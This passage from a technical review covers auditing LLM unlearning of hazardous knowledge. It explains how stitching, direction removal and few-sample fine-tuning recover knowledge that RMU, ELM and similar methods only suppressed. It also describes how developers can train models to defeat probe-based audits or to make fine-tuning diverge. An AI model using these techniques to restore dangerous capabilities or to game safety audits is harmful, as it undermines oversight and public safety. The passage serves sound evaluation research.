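| Original with RMU layers 6 to 8 | 30% |
| ELM with original layers 6 and 7 restored | 60% |
| ELM with original layers 7 and 8 restored | 64% |
| Original with ELM layers 6 to 8 | 24% |

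The three layers edited by RMU block the knowledge only when they work together. This also helps identify the source of the recovered answers. Stitching at layer 6 gives the RMU model only one layer from the original model, so any biology the original model supplied must have come from that layer. But restoring layer 7 while leaving the edited layer 6 in place works almost as well. For the restored layers to have supplied the missing facts, each would have to hold nearly all of them. It is much more likely that most of the knowledge survives in the layers RMU didn't edit, and that restoring one edited layer stops the scrambling.

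The SimNPO result needs more caution because SimNPO changes every layer. At layer 14, the donor contributes 14 layers that differ from the receiver's, so it could much more easily supply the answer itself. No short run of layers accounts for the change. Restoring the best single layer brings the score only to 55%, while restoring eight consecutive layers, starting anywhere from layer 6 to layer 11, brings it to 62–64%. Putting up to eight consecutive SimNPO layers into the original model never lowers its score below 57%.

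Stitching does not always succeed when training has changed every layer. Sharma and Trivedi trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, updating all its weights, in five runs that varied the amount of data, the number of passes and the random seed. Stitching did not bring refusals even halfway back to the base model's rate at any layer in any run. Recovery was therefore not guaranteed in SimNPO, where 18 altered layers were still running. It shows that those layers can still process the original model's activations, whether or not they hold any knowledge of biology.

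### A receiver that never learned the facts

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the control most relevant to retention. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all the fictitious authors in TOFU and another on all but 5% of the material. The second copy still predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about the omitted facts, presumably because many are easy to guess from the wording. When the researchers replaced a single vector, its activation at the last position, with the one from the first copy, it predicted 100% of them.

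The receiver never had the knowledge, so it must have come from the donor. Stitching at the last few layers is almost certain to succeed because little of the receiver is left to run, but for many tokens it already worked at an intermediate layer. Kim and colleagues define a token's boundary as the earliest layer at and after which stitching always succeeds. The donor is still forming the answer until this boundary, after which almost any related model can read it out. The boundary varied widely between tokens, so no single layer is safe to use for all questions.

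An auditor should therefore run the same layer sweep with a reference model as the receiver. If the unlearned model recovers the answers at layers where the reference model still fails, the unlearned model's later layers hold something that the reference model lacks. If both succeed at the same layers, the stitch gives no evidence of retention. Sharma and Trivedi's sweeps don't include this comparison.

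### Stitching in the other direction

The auditor can avoid the problem of a donor that contains the knowledge by swapping the roles. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses the unlearned model as the donor and the original as the receiver. If the original can still produce the answer from the unlearned model's activations, those activations must contain something useful. But the original also contains the knowledge, so Lee and colleagues measure how much of the answer is lost and compare this with the loss when a reference model is the donor.

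They stitch only the positions that predict the answer's tokens. For each layer l, they calculate the average fall in log-probability across those tokens, D_ref(l) with the reference model as donor and D_unl(l) with the unlearned model. The erased share at that layer is

e(l) = D_unl(l) ÷ D_ref(l), limited to the range 0 to 1

The overall score is the average of e(l), weighted by D_ref(l), over the layers where D_ref(l) exceeds 0.05. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations help the original model as little as the reference model's do, and 0 means that the original model performs as well with the unlearned model's activations as with its own.

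One example tested a model trained to prefer answers such as "I don't know" on the phrase "historical fiction". At layer 13, the reference model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.299 and the unlearned model's lowered it by 0.299, so the erased share was 23%. Over all layers, the score was 0.21. A simpler method, which passes each layer's activation straight through the output matrix, gave 0.80, making the knowledge look mostly erased. The original model's later layers could use information that this fixed linear readout missed.

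Lee and colleagues tested the score on 30 small Llama models trained with the facts and 30 trained without them. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.971, higher than 19 other measures, and the best threshold was 0.77. They also scored 150 unlearned models. The RMU and SimNPO settings that did best on standard measures scored 0.67 and 0.74, both below the threshold, so they would count as having kept some knowledge. An auditor without a reference model can still rank unlearned models by D_unl alone, which gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.994), but cannot tell what level counts as removed. This evidence all comes from TOFU, whose short factual answers are much simpler than a laboratory procedure.

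A high score on this test is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, although a low score is good evidence that it remains. In the block swaps, giving the original model all of RMU's activations from layer 8 just reproduces the RMU model, which scores 30%. A test in this direction would count the knowledge as erased, even though restoring one layer brings it back. Lee and colleagues overwrite fewer positions, which may reduce the problem, but activations that scramble the knowledge without removing it could still produce a high score.

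### Readable and usable information

A probe may read information from the activations that the model's own layers can't use. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) shows how much readable and usable information can differ, using image classifiers that had learned shortcuts. In one dataset, most land birds appear in front of land and most water birds in front of water, so a classifier can identify the type of bird from the background. Lu and Ji examined classifiers that had been treated with various methods to reduce their reliance on the background.

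Within each class of bird, they find the direction v that separates the average activations for the two backgrounds. They discard v if the two groups overlap too much or contain too few pictures. They then amplify whatever each test picture already has along v:

h′ = h + β(v·(h − μ))v

Here μ is the average activation for the class. With the default β of 2, the component along v triples. The classifier's unchanged output layer then labels the picture.

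A linear probe identified the background with about 85% accuracy in both the untreated and the treated classifiers, so probe accuracy did not distinguish them, but amplification did. Lu and Ji measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. Amplification lowered that accuracy by 3 points in a classifier retrained on balanced data and by 28 points in one treated with an adapted unlearning method. Amplifying random directions changed it by no more than half a point. The retrained classifier still encoded the background but had largely stopped using it.

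Lu and Ji combine the two tests in a rough classification:

| | Restoration has little effect | Restoration has a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds little | Probably deleted | The probe missed it |
| Probe finds much | Present but disconnected | Present and usable |

RMU belongs in the top right cell, since the letter probe found little and small edits to the activations brought much of the score back. Disconnecting a hazardous capability gives only limited assurance of safety. Lu and Ji disconnected a shortcut by retraining only the output layer, and a similarly small amount of training might reconnect one. Also, if an auditor's edit fails to restore the capability, that rules out only the edit they tried.

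### Removing a direction without a donor

Sharma and Trivedi's removal of a single direction raised the biology scores of RMU and ELM without using anything from the original model. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edit replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

They applied it at layer 7 for RMU and layer 6 for ELM. MMLU rose slightly, from 55.5% to 56.4% for RMU and from 47.4% to 49.8% for ELM.

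Cybersecurity scores rose only slightly, from 31.3% to 33.2% for RMU and from 29.3% to 33.1% for ELM. This is unsurprising for RMU, because the released model has a separate random direction for each subject, and clearing the biology direction should leave the cybersecurity direction in place. An auditor therefore needs to compute a direction for each subject the claim covers.

SimNPO's gain came from adding the average difference between the two models, which requires the original model. That edit also raised MMLU from 48.9% to 54.9%, so part of the gain in biology probably came from repairing general damage. The auditor should not count all of it as recovered hazardous knowledge.

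Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what an edit restores. Removing a direction makes the RMU model's writing fluent again, but some of its answers on hazardous subjects remain wrong. The same kind of edit can more than double the WMDP score of a model that writes incoherently on every prompt, because the score depends only on which of four letters the model gives the highest probability. An auditor should ask the edited model for written answers and check whether its explanations support the letters it chooses.

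### When a stitch is evidence of retention

The unlearned model can be compared with a reference model as receiver only if activations from the same donor work in both. They did in Kim and colleagues' two models, because both came from the same base model. The comparison therefore suits knowledge acquired in a late stage of training, since a developer can repeat that stage from the same base model without the hazardous data.

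Models acquire hazardous biology knowledge mostly during pretraining, so the natural reference is a model trained from scratch on filtered text. Such a model would probably fail to work with the original model's activations, as Lenc and Vedaldi's networks did, regardless of what knowledge it contained. By comparison, the unlearned model would then appear to have retained knowledge. A trained connector would fix the mismatch, but it could also learn the answers from its training labels, as in Smith and colleagues' experiments.

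To test a claim that a capability was removed, the auditor should first compare the modified model's weights with the original's. If only a few layers differ, restoring them one at a time brings in little from the original, so if the capability returns, that is strong evidence that the rest of the modified model kept the knowledge. If every layer differs, a full stitch can show roughly where the behavior changed, but evidence that the model kept the knowledge has to come from edits that bring in no question-specific information from the original.

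## Fine-tuning on a few examples

A short training run can show that a model kept its knowledge, provided the training data don't contain the answers to the test questions. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B on 10 samples of ordinary biology text. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the original model's 64.4%, and its MMLU score fell by less than two percentage points.

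Earlier that year, Li and colleagues had taken their probe results as evidence that RMU did more than hide the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues also found little in the activations. They passed each layer's activations through the model's output matrix and took the most likely of the four letters as the answer. The best layer scored 31.8% in the RMU model and 66.2% in the original, a recovered share of 17%, compared with 93% after fine-tuning. Ten samples of general biology can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions on other topics, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights even though the probes had missed it.

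The same amount of training raised the score of a model unlearned with NPO from 29.5% to 52.7%, and that of a model merely trained to refuse hazardous questions from 27.9% to 57.0%. By this test, RMU gave no more protection than refusal training.

### How to run the test

Take again the developer who claims to have removed a model's knowledge of beekeeping. The auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the questions by fact. The training questions cover some facts and the test questions cover others, and nobody should be able to work out a test answer from the training material.
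2. Prepare several training sets, such as beekeeping questions on the training facts, text about other insects, and general Wikipedia articles.
3. Fix a budget in advance, in examples and in training steps.
4. Vary the settings within that budget, above all the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Choose the best run on a validation set.
5. Score the chosen run once on the test questions, both by letter and by written answer.
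6. Compare the model's score on a general exam before and after. If general ability has collapsed, the run can't show what the model knows.

The auditor then does the same with the original model and a reference model.

Fine-tuning can update every weight, or it can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to W. At rank 16, which Che and colleagues used, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. Trying both is worthwhile because TAR, for example, resists some full fine-tuning but is vulnerable to methods like LoRA.

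### Training on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) trained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others, so they could distinguish recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge.

They define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. An unlearning method has removed the date only if the weights it leaves behind would not differ predictably between the two cases. With θ for the trained weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning and Y for the correct answer, the condition is

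I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They split the facts at random into a training set T and a test set V. The developer unlearns both sets, and the attacker fine-tunes the model on T and then asks it about V. If the facts are independent, T contains no information about V, so a score on V well above chance must come from information still in the weights. Training on T can recover facts in V because the developer suppressed both sets with the same intervention, and undoing it for one tends to undo it for the other.

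Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B, with five groups of 157 questions. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. One dataset asked for the years of 20th-century events and another came from MMLU. The third was WMDP without its skill-based questions and near-duplicates, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They used plain text to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning.

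They tested RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the model's error on forget text while lowering it on retain text. On all three datasets, fine-tuning restored the unlearned models to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. Accuracy on the forgotten years stayed high after fine-tuning even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%.

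Deeb and Roger's 88% is one raw accuracy divided by another, without subtracting chance, so it is not a recovered share. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 57.2% and a recovered share of about 80%, while guessing alone would give a rate of 38%. However, they also fine-tuned the original model before scoring it, so practice with the question format should raise both accuracies.

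They checked the design with randomly generated names and birth years. A model with no earlier training on this data reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T. Some of the excess over 25% probably comes from using the test questions to pick the best of six learning rates and six training passes.

They also built a model that was certain to retain hidden knowledge after unlearning. They taught it the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on these fell to 35%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 83%. An auditor can check a test setup on such a pair of models, one that lacks the knowledge and one in which it is hidden.

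When a model had learned the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning, the attack recovered most of them after RMU but less than 35% after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning leaves shallow traces that are easier to erase. If so, TOFU and other benchmarks that teach made-up facts this way will make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge acquired in pretraining. The result was also fragile, since the attack had succeeded on an earlier version of the data in which a few names appeared twice with different birth years.

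The audit can miss knowledge that is still in the model. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, undoing the suppression of T might not restore V. The test also requires independent facts, and a skill such as programming doesn't split into them, so the test suits knowledge about pathogens better than laboratory technique.

### Eight methods and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 1,600 samples of hazardous biology papers, and saved eight versions of the model from each method as the unlearning progressed. With one TAR model that its developers had released, this made 65 models. Besides RMU, ELM, TAR and gradient difference, the methods were:

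- RMU+LAT, which adds adversarial disturbances to the activations during RMU training.
- RepNoise, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise.
- RR (representation rerouting), which turns those activations perpendicular to their original direction.
- PB&J, which applies projections chosen to do the most harm on hazardous text and the least on ordinary text.

Five of the eleven attacks changed only the prompt. Three searched automatically for strings of tokens, one had a second language model propose text, and one used a handwritten introduction. The other six tampered with the model. One disturbed its input embeddings, one disturbed its activations at layer 5, one pruned 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it (LoRA on Wikipedia text, LoRA on biology papers, and full fine-tuning on biology papers). Each attack had to use the same change for all questions, so it could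 not force the right answer one question at a time.

The table shows the version of each method that best combined a low WMDP score with preserved general ability. The recovered share compares each model's score after tampering to the original model's score of 71% after the same kind of attack. The last column shows scores on MT-Bench, a test of long written answers, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Model | Own answers | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered share | Long answers |
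|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 100% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 91% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 0.68 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 85% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 87% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 100% | 0.76 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 89% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 24% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% | 0.78 |

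No prompt attack raised any of the eight unlearned models above 39%, so unlearning would have appeared successful in all of them if they had been audited only with prompts. After tampering, only TAR's score stayed low, and TAR could barely write a coherent answer even before any attack.

Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering. The better of the LoRA and full runs matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. A fine-tuning score is therefore a cautious estimate of what some untried prompt might extract. This holds only for the same test, since score gains on WMDP from tampering poorly predicted the models' results on a separate biology evaluation from the Institute.

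Che and colleagues report that, for every unlearning method that left the model usable, fine-tuning raised the WMDP score by more than 30 points within 16 steps on at most 128 examples. Their list of settings also includes four runs of 25 to 50 steps on 400 examples, so some of the highest scores may have come from runs beyond that limit. This doesn't affect the result of their shortest run, in which a single update, computed from 64 samples of harmless biology papers, raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One such update could hardly teach a model that much hazardous biology. The longer runs on hazardous papers might have taught it some, and Che and colleagues had no model without the knowledge to compare against.

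### Weak settings recover nothing

When fine-tuning recovers nothing, the fine-tuning run itself may be at fault. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) unlearned a tenth of the TOFU material from Llama-3.2-1B, then fine-tuned the model for one pass on forgotten and kept material together. They measured extraction strength, which is one minus the fraction of an answer that the model must see before it can complete the rest. A model that needs the first six words of a ten-word answer scores 0.4.

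| Learning rate | RMU | Retrained reference | RMU's general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.581 |
| 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.584 |
| 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.068 | 0.587 |
| 0.00002 | 0.611 | 0.103 | 0.592 |
| 0.00005 | 0.358 | 0.135 | 0.550 |
| 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.109 | 0.445 |

RMU appeared to succeed at the lowest learning rate but clearly failed when that rate was doubled. At the highest rate, fine-tuning damaged the model so much that RMU again looked almost like the reference. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, mattered just as much. At the highest rate, plain gradient descent left RMU at 0.035, while the Adagrad optimizer brought it to 0.597.

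Chen and colleagues disregard any fine-tuning setting that recovers no knowledge from models treated with any of the methods they compare. An auditor with only one model to test can't make that comparison, but can try each setting on a model known to contain hidden knowledge, like the one Deeb and Roger built, and disregard the settings that fail to recover it.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, varied the learning rate for nine unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted the steps each model needed to pass 60% on WMDP biology, and stopped at 510. Part of their results:

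| Model | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, not unlearned | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | Not reached (56%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| SimNPO | Not reached (50%) | 63 | 40 | 30 |
| TAR | Not reached (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

All nine methods failed at each of the three highest learning rates tested. The model that had not undergone unlearning (first row) started at only 48% on this test and also needed some training, presumably to learn how to answer in the required form. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model unlearned with RMU needed only 10 more steps than that model.

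TAR failed here after 66 to 126 steps at the higher learning rates. In Che and colleagues' study, only one of the nine fine-tuning runs raised the TAR model's score by more than 10 points. The larger budget probably explains most of the difference, though the two groups also used different TAR models.

A developer can also make fine-tuning fail on purpose. Rosati and colleagues decompose a weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They multiply the largest of these by a factor α to get Σ̃, and then add a compensating layer:

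(UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ)(UΣ̃Vᵀ) = UΣVᵀ = W

The model's answers stay the same, but the loss becomes extremely steep in some directions. Any learning rate high enough for the model to learn makes training diverge. With α set to 10,000 in five layers of an ELM model, every run diverged within about 10 steps, and the WMDP score never recovered.

This procedure does not remove knowledge. The researchers also prove that an attacker who understands it can undo it by splitting each stretched matrix into several with smaller singular values, which makes the model larger. For example, the attacker can replace a matrix whose largest singular value is 10,000 with four whose largest singular values are about 10 each. Rosati and colleagues count divergence as a success for the defense, which is reasonable when measuring how hard a model is to retrain. In a capability audit, however, a diverged run is a failed measurement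 and should never count as a pass.

Fine-tuning on a few examples can also miss knowledge that a model retains. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), standard relearning attacks with a few pictures of a forgotten class failed to restore accuracy in image classifiers. The paper's alternative is to compute a prototype p for the class, a typical point in the activation space, and set the class's output weights to 2p and its offset to −‖p‖². The score is then highest for activations closest to the prototype. Much like a probe, this method is a linear readout of frozen activations, so it fits the earlier finding that probes are good at detecting forgotten image classes.

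### Whether unrelated text is enough

Restoring a capability with harmless training data is better evidence that the model kept the knowledge than restoring it with hazardous data, since harmless text can't supply the missing facts. Researchers disagree about how often harmless data works. Łucki and colleagues restored most of RMU's score with 10 samples that they call unrelated. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes models that again produced words absent from the training text, such as the name Hermione Granger after training on information about other Harry Potter characters. But in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples restored the knowledge fully only if they came from the forgotten material or were relevant to it.

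Much of the disagreement may be about the word "unrelated". Łucki and colleagues took their samples from general biology papers, which contain none of the hazardous facts but are close to them in subject and style. They are probably similar enough to disrupt a method that has to detect hazardous biology before suppressing it.

Format matters too. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned unlearned models on both multiple-choice questions and running text. Recovery tended to take fewer samples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. (They also cite Łucki and colleagues for a recovery to 62.4% from five harmless samples, but those five came from the hazardous set.)

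Chen and colleagues' results on the larger Llama-3.2-3B show that fine-tuning on harmless data can fail badly at recovering knowledge a model still has. Extraction strength for the RMU model began at 0.034. Training on kept material alone raised it to 0.058, training on forgotten material alone raised it to 0.075, and training on both raised it to 0.810. The combined run also had more training steps, so the mixture may not explain the whole increase. The retrained reference model reached only 0.075 after the same combined run, so the run itself added very little new knowledge.

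They explain the weakness of harmless data by looking at how a weight gets updated. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight W_ij, which connects input j to output i, is

∂Loss/∂W_ij = g_i · x_j

where x_j is the input's activation and g_i is the error signal at the output. If input j is active only on hazardous text, x_j is close to zero during harmless training and the weight hardly moves. Any suppression that sits in such weights will survive.

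Chen and colleagues developed an unlearning method that sets 3% of the weights in a model's feed-forward layers to zero, choosing those that matter more for the forget text than for the retain text. They tested it with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. After harmless fine-tuning, the pruned model's score fell from 42.9% to 41.7%, while an RMU version's score rose from 47.9% to 55.2%. The pruned model would pass an audit that used only harmless data, but this is weak evidence of removal because the method is designed to withstand such training. Pruning also lowered the model's MMLU score by 12 points.

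An auditor should first fine-tune the model on harmless text. If the capability returns, it was not removed, because harmless text could not have taught it. If it doesn't return, the auditor should next fine-tune on text about the hazardous subject that covers different facts from the test.

### When the run teaches the answers

Even when the test questions cover different facts from the training questions, fine-tuning can teach a model to answer them. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Fine-tuning Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of these questions significantly raised its accuracy on the rest. Phi-1.5 had no knowledge of these authors to recover, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and correct answers were written, or in what the authors had in common. If an auditor ran this test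 on an unlearned model without a control, the gain would look like recovered knowledge.

Forced choice adds another source of error. When Feng and colleagues scored fine-tuned, unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B by the likeliest of the four answer letters, accuracy on WMDP biology returned to about the original model's level. Accuracy recovered much less when they scored the same models by the average log-probability of each answer's text, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. An optimized prompt prefix produced a similar gap, with 53.9% accuracy by letter and 26.3% by answer text.

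The lower scores don't prove that the knowledge is gone, because the probability of an answer text also depends on its wording, and a short fine-tuning run on multiple-choice questions mostly trains the model to choose letters. But a capability that returns only as a preference among four letters is much less useful to someone planning an attack. As with edited activations, a claim that the hazard is back should therefore be based on answers the model writes out.

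Feng and colleagues also argue that an optimized prefix might itself supply the answers. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, and specifying the right letter for 55% of some 1,300 questions takes about 1,430. To test this, they overfitted a small Llama model to the WMDP biology questions and used it to optimize a prefix. Placing that prefix before the questions raised the original small model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

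By the same calculation, fine-tuning has room to store far more answers than a prefix, since even LoRA adjusts millions of numbers, but the answers must still come from somewhere. The prefix in the demonstration came from a model that had trained on the whole test, so it could have picked up the answers there. Łucki and colleagues optimized their prefix on six questions, and Deeb and Roger fine-tuned on facts chosen to reveal nothing about the test. In those cases, the answers to the remaining questions had no obvious source except the unlearned model. The more realistic worry is that the training examples and the test questions share clues, which calls for a control.

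### Comparison with models that never learned

Chen and colleagues' longest runs on Llama-3.2-1B show why a single score after fine-tuning is hard to interpret without a comparison model that never had the knowledge. All the models trained on forgotten and kept material together, and the scores are again extraction strengths.

| Passes through the data | RMU | NPO | Pruned model | Retrained reference |
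|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 | 0.365 |

After one pass through the examples, NPO and the pruned model score only slightly above the reference model, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the capability was removed from both. After ten passes, they score far above the reference, but the reference has also learned a lot, and an auditor using a fixed limit of 0.3 would wrongly fail it. Comparing the full learning curves avoids both mistakes and shows that all three unlearned models relearn faster than the reference, RMU by far the fastest.

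*Beyond Data Filtering* reports the same comparison for knowledge acquired in pretraining. The researchers trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. Some models saw every article, some saw none on biology, and others saw none on biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science. The researchers then fine-tuned each filtered model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its error on biology matched the unfiltered model's.

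| Model | Steps to match | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles filtered out | 325 | 85 million |
| Related sciences filtered out too | 350 | 92 million |

The RMU model recovered about seven times as fast as the strictly filtered model, so most of its recovery can't have come from the fine-tuning text. The runs were large, with each step using about 260,000 biology tokens, so two steps would use up the half-million-token limit that Roland and colleagues set. The result is also limited to how well small models predict text, so it doesn't show how fast a large model would relearn to answer hazardous questions.

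The gap depends on how the reference was filtered. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion weights in three ways. They left out whole medical documents, kept the documents but skipped the training signal from medical tokens, or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers, at whichever learning rate worked fastest, until it matched an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. The model that skipped the training signal needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many.

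Documents that pass a filter can still contain scattered medical sentences, so the document-filtered model had probably learned some medicine. Using it as the reference would make RMU look nearly as good as never having learned the subject. The model that saw placeholders could make RMU look worse than it is, because that model may have had to learn basic medical vocabulary before anything else. An auditor should first test the reference model's knowledge of the subject and, if possible, use more than one reference.

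Rosati and colleagues also included O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model in their sweep. At a learning rate of 0.00001, its score rose only from 41% to 48% in 510 steps, while RMU's score passed 60% in 30. At 0.00003, the filtered model's score passed 60% after about 126 steps, compared with 23 for RMU. The two models differ in design and starting score, so the ratio of their step counts is only a rough comparison. But an audit that allowed 200 steps at the higher rate and failed every model above 60% would have wrongly failed a model that never learned the filtered material.

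## Models trained to pass the probe

The probe scores for RMU, ELM and SimNPO came from models that nobody had trained to defeat a probe. If auditors adopted linear probes as a standard test, developers would know about the test in advance and could train for it. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) argues similarly that probes meant to catch jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) had been tested only against attackers who neither knew of them nor optimized against them, and that an attacker who did could easily get past them. A developer who knows about an audit could likewise train to pass it, even without bad intentions, since choosing the version of a model with the lowest probe score is a mild form of training on the test.

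Output tests lose value in the same way. Yang and Yeung found that methods that train on particular phrasings of a fact mostly suppress only those phrasings. Reworded questions exposed leftover knowledge in 77–87% of the resulting models.

### How a probe becomes a training target

A developer can take the forgetting and retention losses of an ordinary unlearning method and add the probe's own loss with a minus sign:

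L_forget + α·L_retain − β·L_probe

Training then changes the model's weights so that the probe makes more errors. The constant β sets how much this aim counts relative to the other two.

The added term depends only on what the probe can detect, so training can satisfy it without removing any knowledge from the model. Suppose an option probe computes w·h + b, with right options at +1 along w and wrong options at −1. Training can defeat this probe by moving both groups to 0, which changes only one of Zephyr-7B's 4,096 dimensions. If right and wrong options also differ along another direction, a newly fitted probe will still separate them. Training can also stop the model from retrieving the answer while leaving the fact in its weights, as RMU appears to do.

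Rupa and Andy showed that a model may rely little on the direction a probe uses. They fitted a probe to detect memorized passages at layer 4 of Pythia-70M and removed its direction from the activations. The gap they use as evidence of memorization fell from 0.44 to −0.19 at that layer. But the model still recited the passages, and the log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116 nats, which makes each token at most about 11% less likely. Later layers also partly rebuilt the signal.

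### Probe-Geometry Alignment

In May 2026, Rupa and Andy introduced Probe-Geometry Alignment (PGA), which trains a model against their memorization probe. At each chosen layer, PGA aligns the activations of memorized and comparison passages along the single direction the probe uses, and does not constrain the other directions. They refit the probe during training, every 25 steps on Pythia-70M and every 10 on Mistral-7B. For GPT-2 Medium, they had too few passages to fit a reliable direction, so they removed two directions at layer 21 while the model ran.

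The first version of their paper reported that PGA had erased the memorization signal, because probe accuracy on held-out passages fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The revised version also gives accuracies corrected for a probe that points the wrong way:

| Model | First version | Revised version, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 6% | 94% |
| Pythia-70M | 7% | 86–100% at the deepest layer |
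| Mistral-7B | 45% | 50–71% at the trained layers, 88% at the best layer |

For GPT-2 Medium, the two columns show the same result, before and after reversing the probe's answers. Rupa and Andy now conclude that alignment "reversed the orientation of the readout" without removing the information.

### Two ways to score below chance

A probe fitted before training can score below chance afterward because training has pushed the activations past the point where the two groups overlap. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports this reversal in two reasoning models, although the unlearning did not target a probe. The researchers gave each model the same items under two contrasting conditions. In QwQ, the average position of activations from the first condition along the original model's direction moved from +176 to −171 at layer 56. A newly fitted probe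 still separated the two conditions with 93–99% accuracy. This shows that a probe's reading can reverse while the conditions remain almost perfectly separable. It doesn't prove that the deceptive behavior survived, because the conditions differ in the prompt itself.

Rupa and Andy's probes were newly fitted, so overshooting does not explain their reversals. A likely cause is the way they held out passages. They fitted the probe on all passages but one, scored it on the remaining passage, and repeated this for each. Take four memorized passages, each paired with a comparison passage, and suppose that alignment has brought the average difference between the pairs to zero. The four differences might be +3, +1, −2 and −2. Without the first pair, the others average −1, so a probe fitted to them expects memorized passages to have lower values and gets the first pair wrong. The same happens with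 every pair. If n differences d_1 to d_n sum to zero, then the average without pair j is

−d_j ÷ (n − 1)

which always has the opposite sign from d_j. A probe based on average differences would therefore score 0%, and its reversal 100%, whatever the four passages were.

The reversal works here because training balanced these passages, and there is no reason to expect it to work on passages outside the training set. Corrected accuracy can therefore overstate how much information remains, while raw accuracy understates it. Testing on passages the developer did not train on would settle the question. Rupa and Andy came close to this on Pythia-70M when they chose three directions to remove without using the passage under test. A refitted probe still classified 55–87% of the held-out cases correctly, with no reversal, which suggests that some information remained.

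The Pythia-70M experiments used only seven or eight memorized passages, and a corrected accuracy of 93% at the best layer would not be significant on their scrambled-label test.

### Other readers and the cost to the model

Rupa and Andy then simulated an attacker who could use eight kinds of classifier, including nonlinear ones, and average the activations over all token positions. PGA had trained only on the last position. A new linear probe on the averages reached 91–96% in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia-70M, and the best of the eight classifiers reached 98%.

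They responded by training against the averaged activations too. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 55% at layer 3, but the best nonlinear classifier still reached 79% there, and accuracy at the deepest layer was back at 93%. The wider training also made the model recite less, lowering the log-probability of the memorized text by 4.84 nats, compared with 3.25 before. Performance on other text worsened by a further 0.324 nats.

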